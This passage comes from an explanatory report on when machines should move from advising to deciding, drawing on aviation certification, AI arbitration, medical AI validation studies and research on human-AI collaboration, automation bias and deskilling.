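| 3B: unsupervised advanced automation | The system alone | Gradual introduction before 2050, with full autonomy probably later |

These levels grade the machine's influence. EASA limits the stakes separately, using aviation's existing assurance levels, which set how rigorously engineers must develop each part of a system. For aircraft systems, the assurance levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. In guidance from March 2024, EASA said it would at first accept machine learning only in parts below level B, with similar limits for air traffic control. It would accept models that learn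 from unlabelled data only at level D. A tool that only advises a pilot is therefore still excluded if its failure could be catastrophic. EASA set these limits because it had little operating experience and because, for the most critical uses, developers had no settled way to show that they had met some of the requirements. It plans to revisit the limits as it gains experience.

EASA also does not allow certified systems to keep learning while in use, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Developers have to retrain the model separately and put the new version through a documented change process. If the model kept learning in the aircraft, it would gradually become different from the version that passed the tests.

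The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and warned against rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. On that view, the sequence should stop at about Level 1.

Progress seems slower than forecast. EASA's AI manager said the agency's framework made a first certification possible in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described draft rules and demonstrations but no approved system. EASA had proposed general rules for Levels 1 and 2 in November 2025 and still had to respond to public comments. A second proposal will apply the rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released draft guidance that covers Level 3 for the first time, with comments due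 by 12 August (EASA, 2026).

### The AI arbitrator

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. On 3 November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes argued entirely in writing (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Both sides must opt in, according to the lawyer Sinnott, and only cases begun after that date qualify.

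The association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Gorer (2026) explains in *AI Arbitration* that the system reads the submissions, identifies the issues and drafts an award for review. A human arbitrator signs the decision and remains responsible for it, so this is a machine decision with prior review.

This starting point limits the risk. Documents-only cases have no live witnesses whose honesty the machine would have to judge, and they are typically of low value. The association already handled many construction cases, so it had past awards for training. But because only willing parties take part, good results would not show how the system handles disputes in which one side would have objected to its use.

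Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports that the association expects a typical case to take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. How much control arbitrators keep depends on how closely they examine the drafts in that shorter time and whether they would have reached the same awards unaided. Courts may start asking similar questions. In June 2026, Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reported an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award because of overreliance on AI.

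In February 2026 the association still limited the tool to documents-only construction disputes, according to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026). The law firm Aceris Law reported plans to extend it during 2026 to insurance disputes and to payment disputes between insurers and healthcare providers, but it is unclear whether this has happened. Changing the type of case while keeping the machine's role the same would make any new failures easier to trace. A system trained on construction awards would still need to start again with tests on past insurance cases.

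## What evidence allows a move to the next stage

Before an organisation gives a machine a larger role, it needs evidence about how the machine will perform in that role. It should test the machine on the people and conditions of the next stage, compare it with whatever it would replace, and weight each error by the harm it does.

### Choosing what to compare the machine with

Suppose that tests on 1,000 referrals at the invented cancer clinic give these results:

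| Who decides | Missed cancers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 3 | 150 |
| Doctors who see the model's label | 1 | 150 |
| Model alone | 2 | 98 |

Doctors at the clinic already see the model's label, and the manager now wants the model to close referrals by itself. The right comparison is with doctors who use the model, because it would replace them. It would miss twice as many cancers as they do. The model's maker could still truthfully say that it beats doctors, because it misses fewer cancers and raises fewer false alarms than unaided doctors.

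The model alone makes fewer total errors, 100 compared with 151. Removing the doctors would avoid 52 false alarms but add one missed cancer, so it would help patients only if a missed cancer is less than 52 times as bad as a false alarm. Zabolotnii and colleagues warn that a system with acceptable average quality can still be dangerous if its most critical errors occur in high-risk cases.

The amount of evidence required should also depend on what action follows the system's output. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* discusses software that identifies structures during gallbladder surgery. It proposes requiring stronger evidence as the software's output gets closer to an irreversible surgical action. It also cautions that better technical performance does not prove that surgeons will injure fewer bile ducts.

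### The rule of three

A run of cases without a serious error is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on its length. Let p be the true rate of serious errors and n the number of independent cases. The chance of seeing no serious error is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

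Utah has used 250 cases without a serious error as the threshold for a medical system. After that many clean cases, the serious error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, a system that handled 100,000 cases a year would make 1,200 serious errors. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases.

Requiring a run with no serious errors will also stop many good systems. A system whose true rate of serious errors is 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 cases without any. Even a system with a tenth of that rate has only a 74% chance. An organisation can instead decide in advance to allow one serious error, but the upper bound on the rate is then about 4.7/n for n cases, so it needs about 47,000 cases to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

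The rule assumes that somebody notices every serious error. If reviewers notice only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. It also assumes that errors are independent. When they are correlated, 30,000 cases from one hospital over one winter may provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent cases would.

Few organisations test for long enough to rule out rare errors. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* reports that silent evaluations of hospital software that predicts when patients will deteriorate lasted 4.4 months on average. A hospital with 1,000 cases a month would collect 4,400 in that time, enough to rule out a serious error rate above about 1 in 1,500. Collecting 30,000 cases would take two and a half years.

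### Less review as the machine's influence grows

When an organisation moves from reviewing every decision to reviewing a sample, it learns less about the machine just as the machine's mistakes start reaching people directly. Suppose reviewers check each case with 10% probability and the machine makes five serious errors. The chance that they check none of the five is 0.9^5, or 59%, so they catch at least one only 41% of the time, even if they recognise every error they check. To catch at least one 95% of the time, they would have to check about 45% of all cases.

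If reviewers check 10% of decisions, the organisation must also let the machine make 300,000 decisions before reviewers have examined 30,000. If the true rate of serious errors is 1 in 10,000, about 30 people will suffer one in the meantime, and reviewers will see about three of those cases.

Reviewers can see more of the errors in the same amount of time if they know where errors are likely to occur. Suppose four of the five errors involve patients with weakened immune systems, who make up a tenth of all cases. Reviewing all of those patients' cases and no others would take no more time than random sampling, and reviewers would see four of the errors. The clinic would still need to check a small random sample of the other cases, because its belief about where errors occur might be wrong.

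For a rare disease, testers can also collect past cases from many hospitals. If a model flags all 300 melanomas in such a collection, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on its miss rate for similar melanomas. A clinic where 2% of referrals are cancer would need 15,000 referrals to gather 300 cancers of any kind. Some harms are too rare even for this approach. The gallbladder review concludes that proving a reduction in major bile duct injuries will probably take comparative studies at many hospitals and prolonged surveillance. If an organisation can't feasibly gather enough cases to rule out a severe harm, it should keep a human check before the decision takes effect.

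### Why good results may not carry over

Even a large, clean test shows only how a system performs with the patients, equipment and staff included in it. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists in a large study of past images but failed in use in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out.

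Missing outcomes can make a model look better than it is. Researchers call labels selective when the true answer is known only for cases in which somebody chose to act. Suppose the invented clinic biopsies only the 116 patients whom its model flags, and finds 18 cancers. The model missed two other patients with cancer, but they were not biopsied, so its sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is actually 90%. Examining a random 100 of the 884 unflagged patients would probably not reveal the problem, because the sample has a 79% chance of including neither of the two. The clinic would do better to look for later diagnoses in all 884, for example through a cancer registry.

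Users also change the results by responding to the machine. If a warning prompts a nurse to prevent a crisis, the crisis never appears in the records and the warning looks like a false alarm. A false alarm can also look correct if it leads doctors to order tests or treatment that researchers later count as signs of the disease.

Finally, the model itself may change. An update can remove old errors and introduce new ones, so clean cases from the previous version don't automatically count towards the next gate. For a small change, rerunning stored cases and adding a short period of silent running may be enough, but a retrained model needs a new count. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 131 studies of products that analyse eye images and found that they generally reported poorly which version of the model they tested.

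### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American company that sells hospital record software, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. University of Michigan researchers later checked the model independently, using 38,455 stays in the university's own hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, reported that it missed 67% of sepsis cases.

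The Michigan researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, about 12% of which involved sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it correctly identified had not received timely antibiotics, so doctors would have had to respond to about 38 patients with alerts to reach one whose treatment was late.

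The difference in AUC came largely from how Epic and the University of Michigan team defined sepsis. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing records and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could score well by flagging patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

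Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of little clinical value. A hospital deciding whether to turn on alerts needs to know whether doctors would learn anything new from them, and the Michigan figures come much closer to measuring that.

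Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. At thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Those thresholds ranged from a score of 14 out of 100 in Michigan to 37 at Emory in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

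This newer test has selective labels too. Wong and colleagues counted sepsis only in patients who received both antibiotics and a laboratory culture, which left out anyone whose sepsis went untreated. Alerts may also have prompted some of those orders, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. The recorded sepsis rate did not change when the hospitals switched versions, so a large effect of this kind is less likely. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. The study did not measure whether the new version saves lives. In August 2025, 95 organisations used the new version, and more than 100 still used the original.

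### Agreement with reviewers is not correctness

Many organisations test a model by how often it agrees with human reviewers, because agreement is easy to measure. Suppose doctors are right in 90% of yes-or-no cases. A model that copies them perfectly is also right 90% of the time, and it would pass a test that requires 90% agreement before the next stage. A model that is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to the doctors' errors, would fail that test because it agrees with them in only 86% of cases.

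This mistake is easy to find. In the review of eye-imaging products, 22% of studies used human performance as the only standard of truth for judging the machine. Angelidis and colleagues also rely on agreement with analysts in the silent stage of their protocol for satellite mapping.

The problem can get worse when developers train each new model on decisions that people made with help from the last one. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) describes this loop mathematically. Suppose the current model has quality u, measured against the truth, and people make decisions of quality u + δ with its help. If the next model learns to reproduce those decisions exactly, its quality is u + δ. Quality therefore rises from one model to the next when people improve on the model's answers, and falls when people make those answers worse. It settles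 where δ is zero, which could be at a high level or a low one.

Two hypothetical clinics, each starting with a model that is right 80% of the time, show why we cannot use agreement to distinguish the two directions.

| Deployment | Clinic A: model alone | Clinic A: doctors with model | Clinic B: model alone | Clinic B: doctors with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| 2 | 85% | 87.5% | 75% | 72.5% |
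| 3 | 87.5% | 88.75% | 72.5% | 71.25% |

At both clinics, each new model perfectly matches the previous round of human decisions, and the gap between the model and the doctors halves every time. Managers who track only agreement could see the same encouraging trend at both, even though Clinic A is heading toward 90% and Clinic B toward 70%.

Sühr and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,408 online participants, who chose which of 18 items to pack to get the most value within a weight limit. A computer can find the best answer, so the researchers knew how good every decision was. Participants achieved 89% of the best possible value when they saw suggestions worth 72% of it, and just under 93% when they saw suggestions worth 92%. The loop would therefore probably have settled at about 92%, slightly above the 91% participants achieved without suggestions.

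That is evidence of improvement, but the task made it easy to compare options. The screen showed the value of both the suggestion and the participant's own selection, and some people still submitted the worse one. Doctors have no such values to compare. The researchers also did not retrain the models on participants' answers, so they inferred the long-run result rather than observed it. They recommend that companies have outside experts verify human diagnoses or follow up with patients. Reviewers should include some cases in which the human and the machine agreed, because checking only disagreements would miss the errors they share.

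### From silent trials to surveillance

In medicine, researchers gather this evidence in an established sequence that starts with a silent trial, moves to a small live study and then a randomised trial, and continues with surveillance after adoption.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at a children's hospital in Toronto that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on images held back from training but 0.50 in a silent trial, in which doctors did not see its predictions and it flagged every kidney. The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger and more often had blockages on the right side, but adjusting for these barely helped. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files while the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the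 AUC to about 0.85, and the retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

A silent trial's results are only as reliable as the ground truth used to check the model's outputs. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials and no formal guidelines for running them. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true at the site.

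*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out DECIDE-AI, a checklist for studies of a system's first live use. Its 27 items, which 151 experts helped to choose, cover usefulness on a small scale, safety, how people work with the system, and preparation for larger trials. The checklist treats doctors as participants alongside patients, because the doctors' experience affects the results. A comparison group is optional, since these studies are usually too small to prove a benefit. Developers may change the system during the study if they do so safely and report it, but they should settle on one version before a definitive trial. The checklist covers what researchers report, so a badly designed study can still follow it fully.

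A randomised trial can then show whether people are better off. The Colorado child-protection trial, for example, found that showing workers the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries, which a study of the score's accuracy could not have established. Surveillance is still necessary afterwards, because even a large trial may include too few cases to reveal a rare harm.

Vasey and colleagues compare early live studies to the first two phases of drug testing, which focus on safety and early signs of benefit before a large phase 3 trial. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) also proposes research phases modelled partly on those for drugs. American regulators do not require such a sequence for most medical AI. Makers usually have to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

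Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised in the United States to registered trials. Three had trials whose main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The count probably misses some trials, because the researchers found registrations through links in the regulator's summaries. Even so, a better search is unlikely to eliminate such a large shortage.

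The comparison with drugs is limited because a drug's chemical composition stays the same after its trial, while a developer can change software every month. A program's effect also depends more on how doctors respond to it. But researchers can run a program silently on thousands of patients, without its output affecting their care, which is impossible with a drug. Regulators could reasonably copy the order of drug trials and their requirement for proof of benefit, but they would also need rules for retesting programs after updates.

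### Rollback triggers and the power to promote

An organisation should fix its rollback triggers before a stage begins, because once managers have cut staff or promised savings, they have a reason to explain away a bad month. Each trigger needs a measurement, a limit and a named person who must act on it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* suggests monitoring changes in the incoming data, false alarms, missed cases, late diagnoses and how often doctors override the system. It also recommends that contracts divide this monitoring between the maker and the hospital. That is sensible because the maker knows when the software changes, while the hospital sees what happens to patients.

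Chance makes the limits for rolling back hard to set. Suppose a clinic accepts a 1% error rate and checks 500 closures a month, so it expects five errors. If it rolled back at six or more, it would have a false alarm in 38% of months when the error rate was still 1%. Rolling back only at ten or more would reduce false alarms to about 3% of those months, but if the error rate doubled, the clinic would miss the change in nearly half of months. A single death or other irreversible harm should be enough to restore prior review while staff investigate.

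Angelidis and colleagues would withdraw a mapping agent's permission to act alone on "any drift", meaning any change in its data or performance. Taken literally, this rule would be triggered constantly, because satellite images vary with the season and the weather. The researchers leave the numerical limits to the emergency service that uses the agent, which makes sense because the service knows the consequences of its mistakes. Anyone setting such limits has little experience to draw on. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found repeated calls for rules on who owns a model and when to retire it, but limited evidence of how organisations decide these things in practice.

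People who stand to gain from moving a system to the next stage should not approve the move. A system's makers have an interest in good results, and only 38% of the eye-imaging studies were independent of them. The other studies' results may still be correct, but the organisation that will use a system has reason to run its own tests. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British evaluation of software that prioritises chest X-rays for possible lung cancer, in which hospital governance teams approved the silent stage and the results contributed to a formal safety case.

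A similar body could decide on later moves to the next stage, with members who understand the work, the statistics and the interests of the people affected. The system's maker could present evidence but not vote. But a nurse who sees the system discharge a seriously ill patient should be able to stop the system without waiting for the body to meet.

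## Whether advising a human is a safe middle stage

Most staged plans have the machine advise people before it decides anything. They assume that a person who sees the machine's advice will do at least as well as the person or the machine would alone. That is true only if people can tell good advice from bad, and experiments suggest that they often can't.

The assumption that advising a human is a safe middle stage combines two claims that need separate tests. Researchers call it augmentation when people do better with the advice than without it, and complementarity when the pair does better than either the person or the machine alone. A hospital deciding whether to show doctors a model's output needs evidence of augmentation. If the model could also work by itself, the hospital needs evidence of complementarity to justify keeping the doctor involved on grounds of accuracy.

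### When people count the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how accurate advice can make a competent person's decisions worse. In one example, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a model each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flag from either one, taken by itself, means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the same patient and their errors are unrelated, the chance is 83%.

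Now suppose the model reads the same X-ray as the doctor in the same way, and always flags the same patients. Its agreement adds no information, so the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the model for an independent second opinion will believe the chance is 83%, and may begin a treatment that the patient almost certainly doesn't need. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

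Most real cases lie between complete independence and complete overlap. Amin and colleagues represent knowledge as a stock of equally reliable clues, and define the overlap, λ, as the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. Suppose a doctor is estimating how much blood a patient has lost. The doctor has 10 clues, and general knowledge of similar patients is worth another 10. On a suitable scale, the doctor's average squared error is 1/(10 + 10), or 0.05. A machine with A clues and the same general knowledge has an error of 1/(10 + A). If the doctor sees the machine's estimate and counts the shared clues twice, the error is:

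Error = 1/T + 2λA/T², where T = 20 + A

The first term is what the error would be if all the machine's clues were new to the doctor. The second is the penalty for overlap. The table gives the errors, multiplied by 1,000, when the doctor already has half of the machine's clues.

| Who makes the estimate | Machine with 8 clues | Machine with 16 clues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Machine alone | 55.6 | 38.5 |
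| Doctor who allows for the overlap | 44.4 | 37.5 |
| Doctor who counts shared clues twice | 45.9 | 40.1 |

A doctor who allows for the overlap beats both machines, and would beat any machine that lacked some of the doctor's clues. A doctor who double-counts still beats the weaker machine but does worse than the stronger one. With these numbers, the machine alone becomes the best choice once it has just over 14 clues.

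More overlap makes advice less useful. Suppose the doctor already has 70% of the machine's clues and double-counts the ones they share. If the machine has fewer than 8 clues, the doctor does worse with its advice than without it. Advising is the best arrangement only between 8 and about 10.6 clues, and above that the machine does best alone. If the overlap is above 75%, advising is never the best arrangement.

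Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if machines keep improving and people don't get better at using them. This assumes a simple model in which people make one kind of mistake and the machine never fails in a way its overall accuracy would not predict. They leave measuring the overlap in real settings to future work, so nobody yet knows the threshold for a cancer clinic, for example. Still, the model gives a clear reason to expect that a threshold exists, and that a machine can pass it while its users still find the advice helpful.

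### Results from 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are mostly evidence about the advisory stage.

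On average, the experiments found augmentation: people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually called a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. They did not find complementarity, because people with AI did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than the people or the AI, whichever was better alone.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. Where people were better, the pair outperformed people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. One group of researchers found both patterns in two tasks that used the same screen, the same pool of participants and AI that was right 73% of the time. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better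 to copy the AI every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, which is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

The pooled results vary greatly, and many participants were students or online workers with no training in the task. The baseline is also slightly too high, because it is the better of two measured scores, and the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck. These problems weaken the average more than they weaken the contrast between tasks that people do better and tasks that the AI does better.

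The AI in these experiments dates from 2023 or earlier. Models have since overtaken people at many more tasks, so if the pattern holds, a person advised by AI now does worse than the AI would alone in more decisions. Newer models could still improve the advised person's decisions, so users may not notice that the AI alone would do better.

A human advised by a machine can make more errors than the machine alone and still be safer, if fewer of those errors are of the worst kind, as in the invented cancer clinic. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) defends human involvement in high-risk work on these grounds, even where AI does better on average. The defence depends on people catching the rare, serious errors, and an organisation has to check whether they do.

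### Radiologists and an accurate model

Professional radiologists are a harder test than online workers. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 of them to read chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw either the image alone or the image with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though they moved their estimates towards the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was very confident but reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also made unsure radiologists more accurate and confident ones less accurate.

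Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes behind this. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading of the same image. Underweighting the prediction can by itself only reduce the benefit of the advice, but treating it as independent can make the advice harmful, as in the model of Amin and colleagues.

The clinical history, which the AI never saw, made radiologists more accurate, so handing every case to the AI would have wasted useful information. When Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide the work, allowing for the cost of radiologists' time, most cases went either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone. Many more would have gone to a radiologist with the AI if radiologists had correctly combined its predictions with their own information.

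The experiment has two main limits. The standard of truth was the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists, so "accuracy" here means agreement with experts. The AI was an image classifier published in 2019. A newer model could also read the clinical history, which would reduce the radiologists' advantage. The radiologist and the model would then use more of the same information, so a better model might be a less useful adviser.

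### A judge with and without a risk score

The Dane County bail trial, which measured how much a risk score influenced a judge, also tested whether the score improved the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted it as an error to release someone who then missed court or committed a crime, or to require cash bail from someone who would have done neither without it. Across 1,891 cases, showing the judge the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate.

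The tool never made decisions by itself in the trial, and nobody can know how the people who had to post bail would have behaved if they had been released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the range of results that the tool alone could have produced. Even with that uncertainty, the tool would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, especially on non-white defendants.

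Whether that makes the judge better depends on how bad each error is. For new violent crime, the judge was clearly preferable if one unnecessary cash bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as one release that led to such a crime. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. At lower ratios, the data did not show clearly which was better, and the tool alone was not clearly preferable at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

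This result does not fit well with the meta-analysis, in which people who outperformed the AI usually gained from its help. The most likely explanation is that the tool gave the judge little new information, since the judge probably already knew most of its inputs.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, and asked it to choose. It too was harsher than the judge. That result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the full case file. The figures are also interim, covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and come from one judge. But they are in line with the wider literature. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on criminal justice and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

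### Language models that advise doctors

A language model can comment on a whole case in words, which gives a doctor more information than a score does. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases and let a random half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Written cases favour the model, because somebody has already examined the patient and decided what to write down. Even so, the doctors who used GPT-4 missed most of the improvement it could have given them.

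Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested a language model on real patients. Most of its care comes from clinical officers, who have about three years of medical training. Penda's AI Consult tool sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officers make every decision. They can ignore a yellow signal, but they have to open and acknowledge a red one before they continue.

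*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the notes found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. About the same share of patients in each group said afterwards that they felt no better (3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without). Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda, so the natural next step was an independent assessment of patients' health.

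Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran that trial with 103 randomly assigned clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failure within 14 days, the main outcome, included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher.

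The 23% isn't good evidence of a benefit, because the raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions. The trial doesn't show that the tool does nothing for patients either, because the researchers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, which was a lot to expect from advice. Michigan Public reports one researcher's estimate that a trial would need about 139,000 people to settle the question.

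The physicians on the trial's expert panel again rated the notes higher when officers had the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the officer's response justified in 28%. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, but a better model will recover only a little of the loss if most of it occurs because officers don't fully follow good advice.

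Neither Penda study tested the model alone, so they provide some evidence of augmentation, at least in the quality of the notes, but none about complementarity. Patients who consult AI directly may gain even less. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which people who asked AI about medical symptoms made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as a web search.

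### Following wrong advice

The officers in Kenya often ignored good advice. Other people follow bad advice against the evidence, which is called automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

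Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than not when the machine's suggestion was wrong. An organisation that relies on reviewers to catch errors should measure their accuracy on such cases separately, because overall accuracy hides it. If the machine is right 95% of the time, radiologists like these would be right in about 80% of all cases, and most of those cases would contain no machine error for them to catch.

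People can therefore give a machine's advice too much weight in one setting and too little in another. Newer models may make the right balance harder to find. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems as excelling at some difficult tasks while failing at simpler ones. A doctor can usually guess which cases a junior colleague will find hard, but the difficulty of a case is a poor guide to whether such a system's advice is right.

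### Losing the skill to check

A long advisory stage can also weaken the human judgement that is supposed to make it safe. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the months afterwards.

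The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, it affects rollback as well as review. After a hospital switched off a failing model, its doctors would be less skilled than they were before the model was introduced, and their old performance would be an outdated baseline.

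Advice can also teach people to make fewer mistakes. At Penda, the share of visits in which AI Consult's initial response was red fell from 45% to 35% during the first study, which suggests that officers had learned to avoid the mistakes it flagged. They still had the tool, though, so the figures don't show how they would have done without it. One possible reason for the difference from the colonoscopy results is that AI Consult responds after the officer has written something, whereas the colonoscopy system points out the growth while the doctor is still looking.

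### Agents and approval fatigue

Mitchell and colleagues argue that using an AI agent weakens the abilities a person needs to supervise it. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator has to take over when something unusual goes wrong.

Someone who uses an agent has to pursue their own goal while also checking the agent's plan, the tools it selects and the likely consequences of each action. After enough routine requests for permission, the user stops paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Even experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes automated tests. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which later agents are trained on careless approvals.

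Their paper presents an argument rather than an experiment. Some of its evidence comes from developers' own accounts, and some from other activities such as essay writing. People who supervise agents therefore probably lose skill, but the loss is poorly measured. The point about volume needs less evidence, because someone who must approve actions faster than they can read them is in the same position as Cigna's doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim.

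### Ways to make the pair work better

Defenders of the advisory stage can reply that these results reflect bad design. The most obvious remedies, explanations and confidence scores, made no significant difference on average in the meta-analysis. Giving advice at the right moment and limiting the number of alerts look more promising. The first version of Penda's tool waited for officers to ask for feedback, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. While developing the second version, Penda found that a warning came too late if it appeared when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, because the officer had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to retract. Penda also found that officers ignored red alerts when there were too many.

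The theory instead suggests showing people what the machine adds. A model could point to an abnormal test result missing from the doctor's notes, rather than give an overall risk that mostly repeats what the doctor knows. Amin and colleagues propose training models to predict what people miss. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues propose adding deliberate pauses at important points, rotating the people who supervise, and setting routines that keep their skills in use.

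Another reply is to divide the cases between the person and the AI instead of combining their judgements, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend and some breast-screening trials have done. The evidence for dividing work is still limited, because only three of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Those pairs did slightly better than either alone, with an effect size of 0.22, but the difference could be due to chance.

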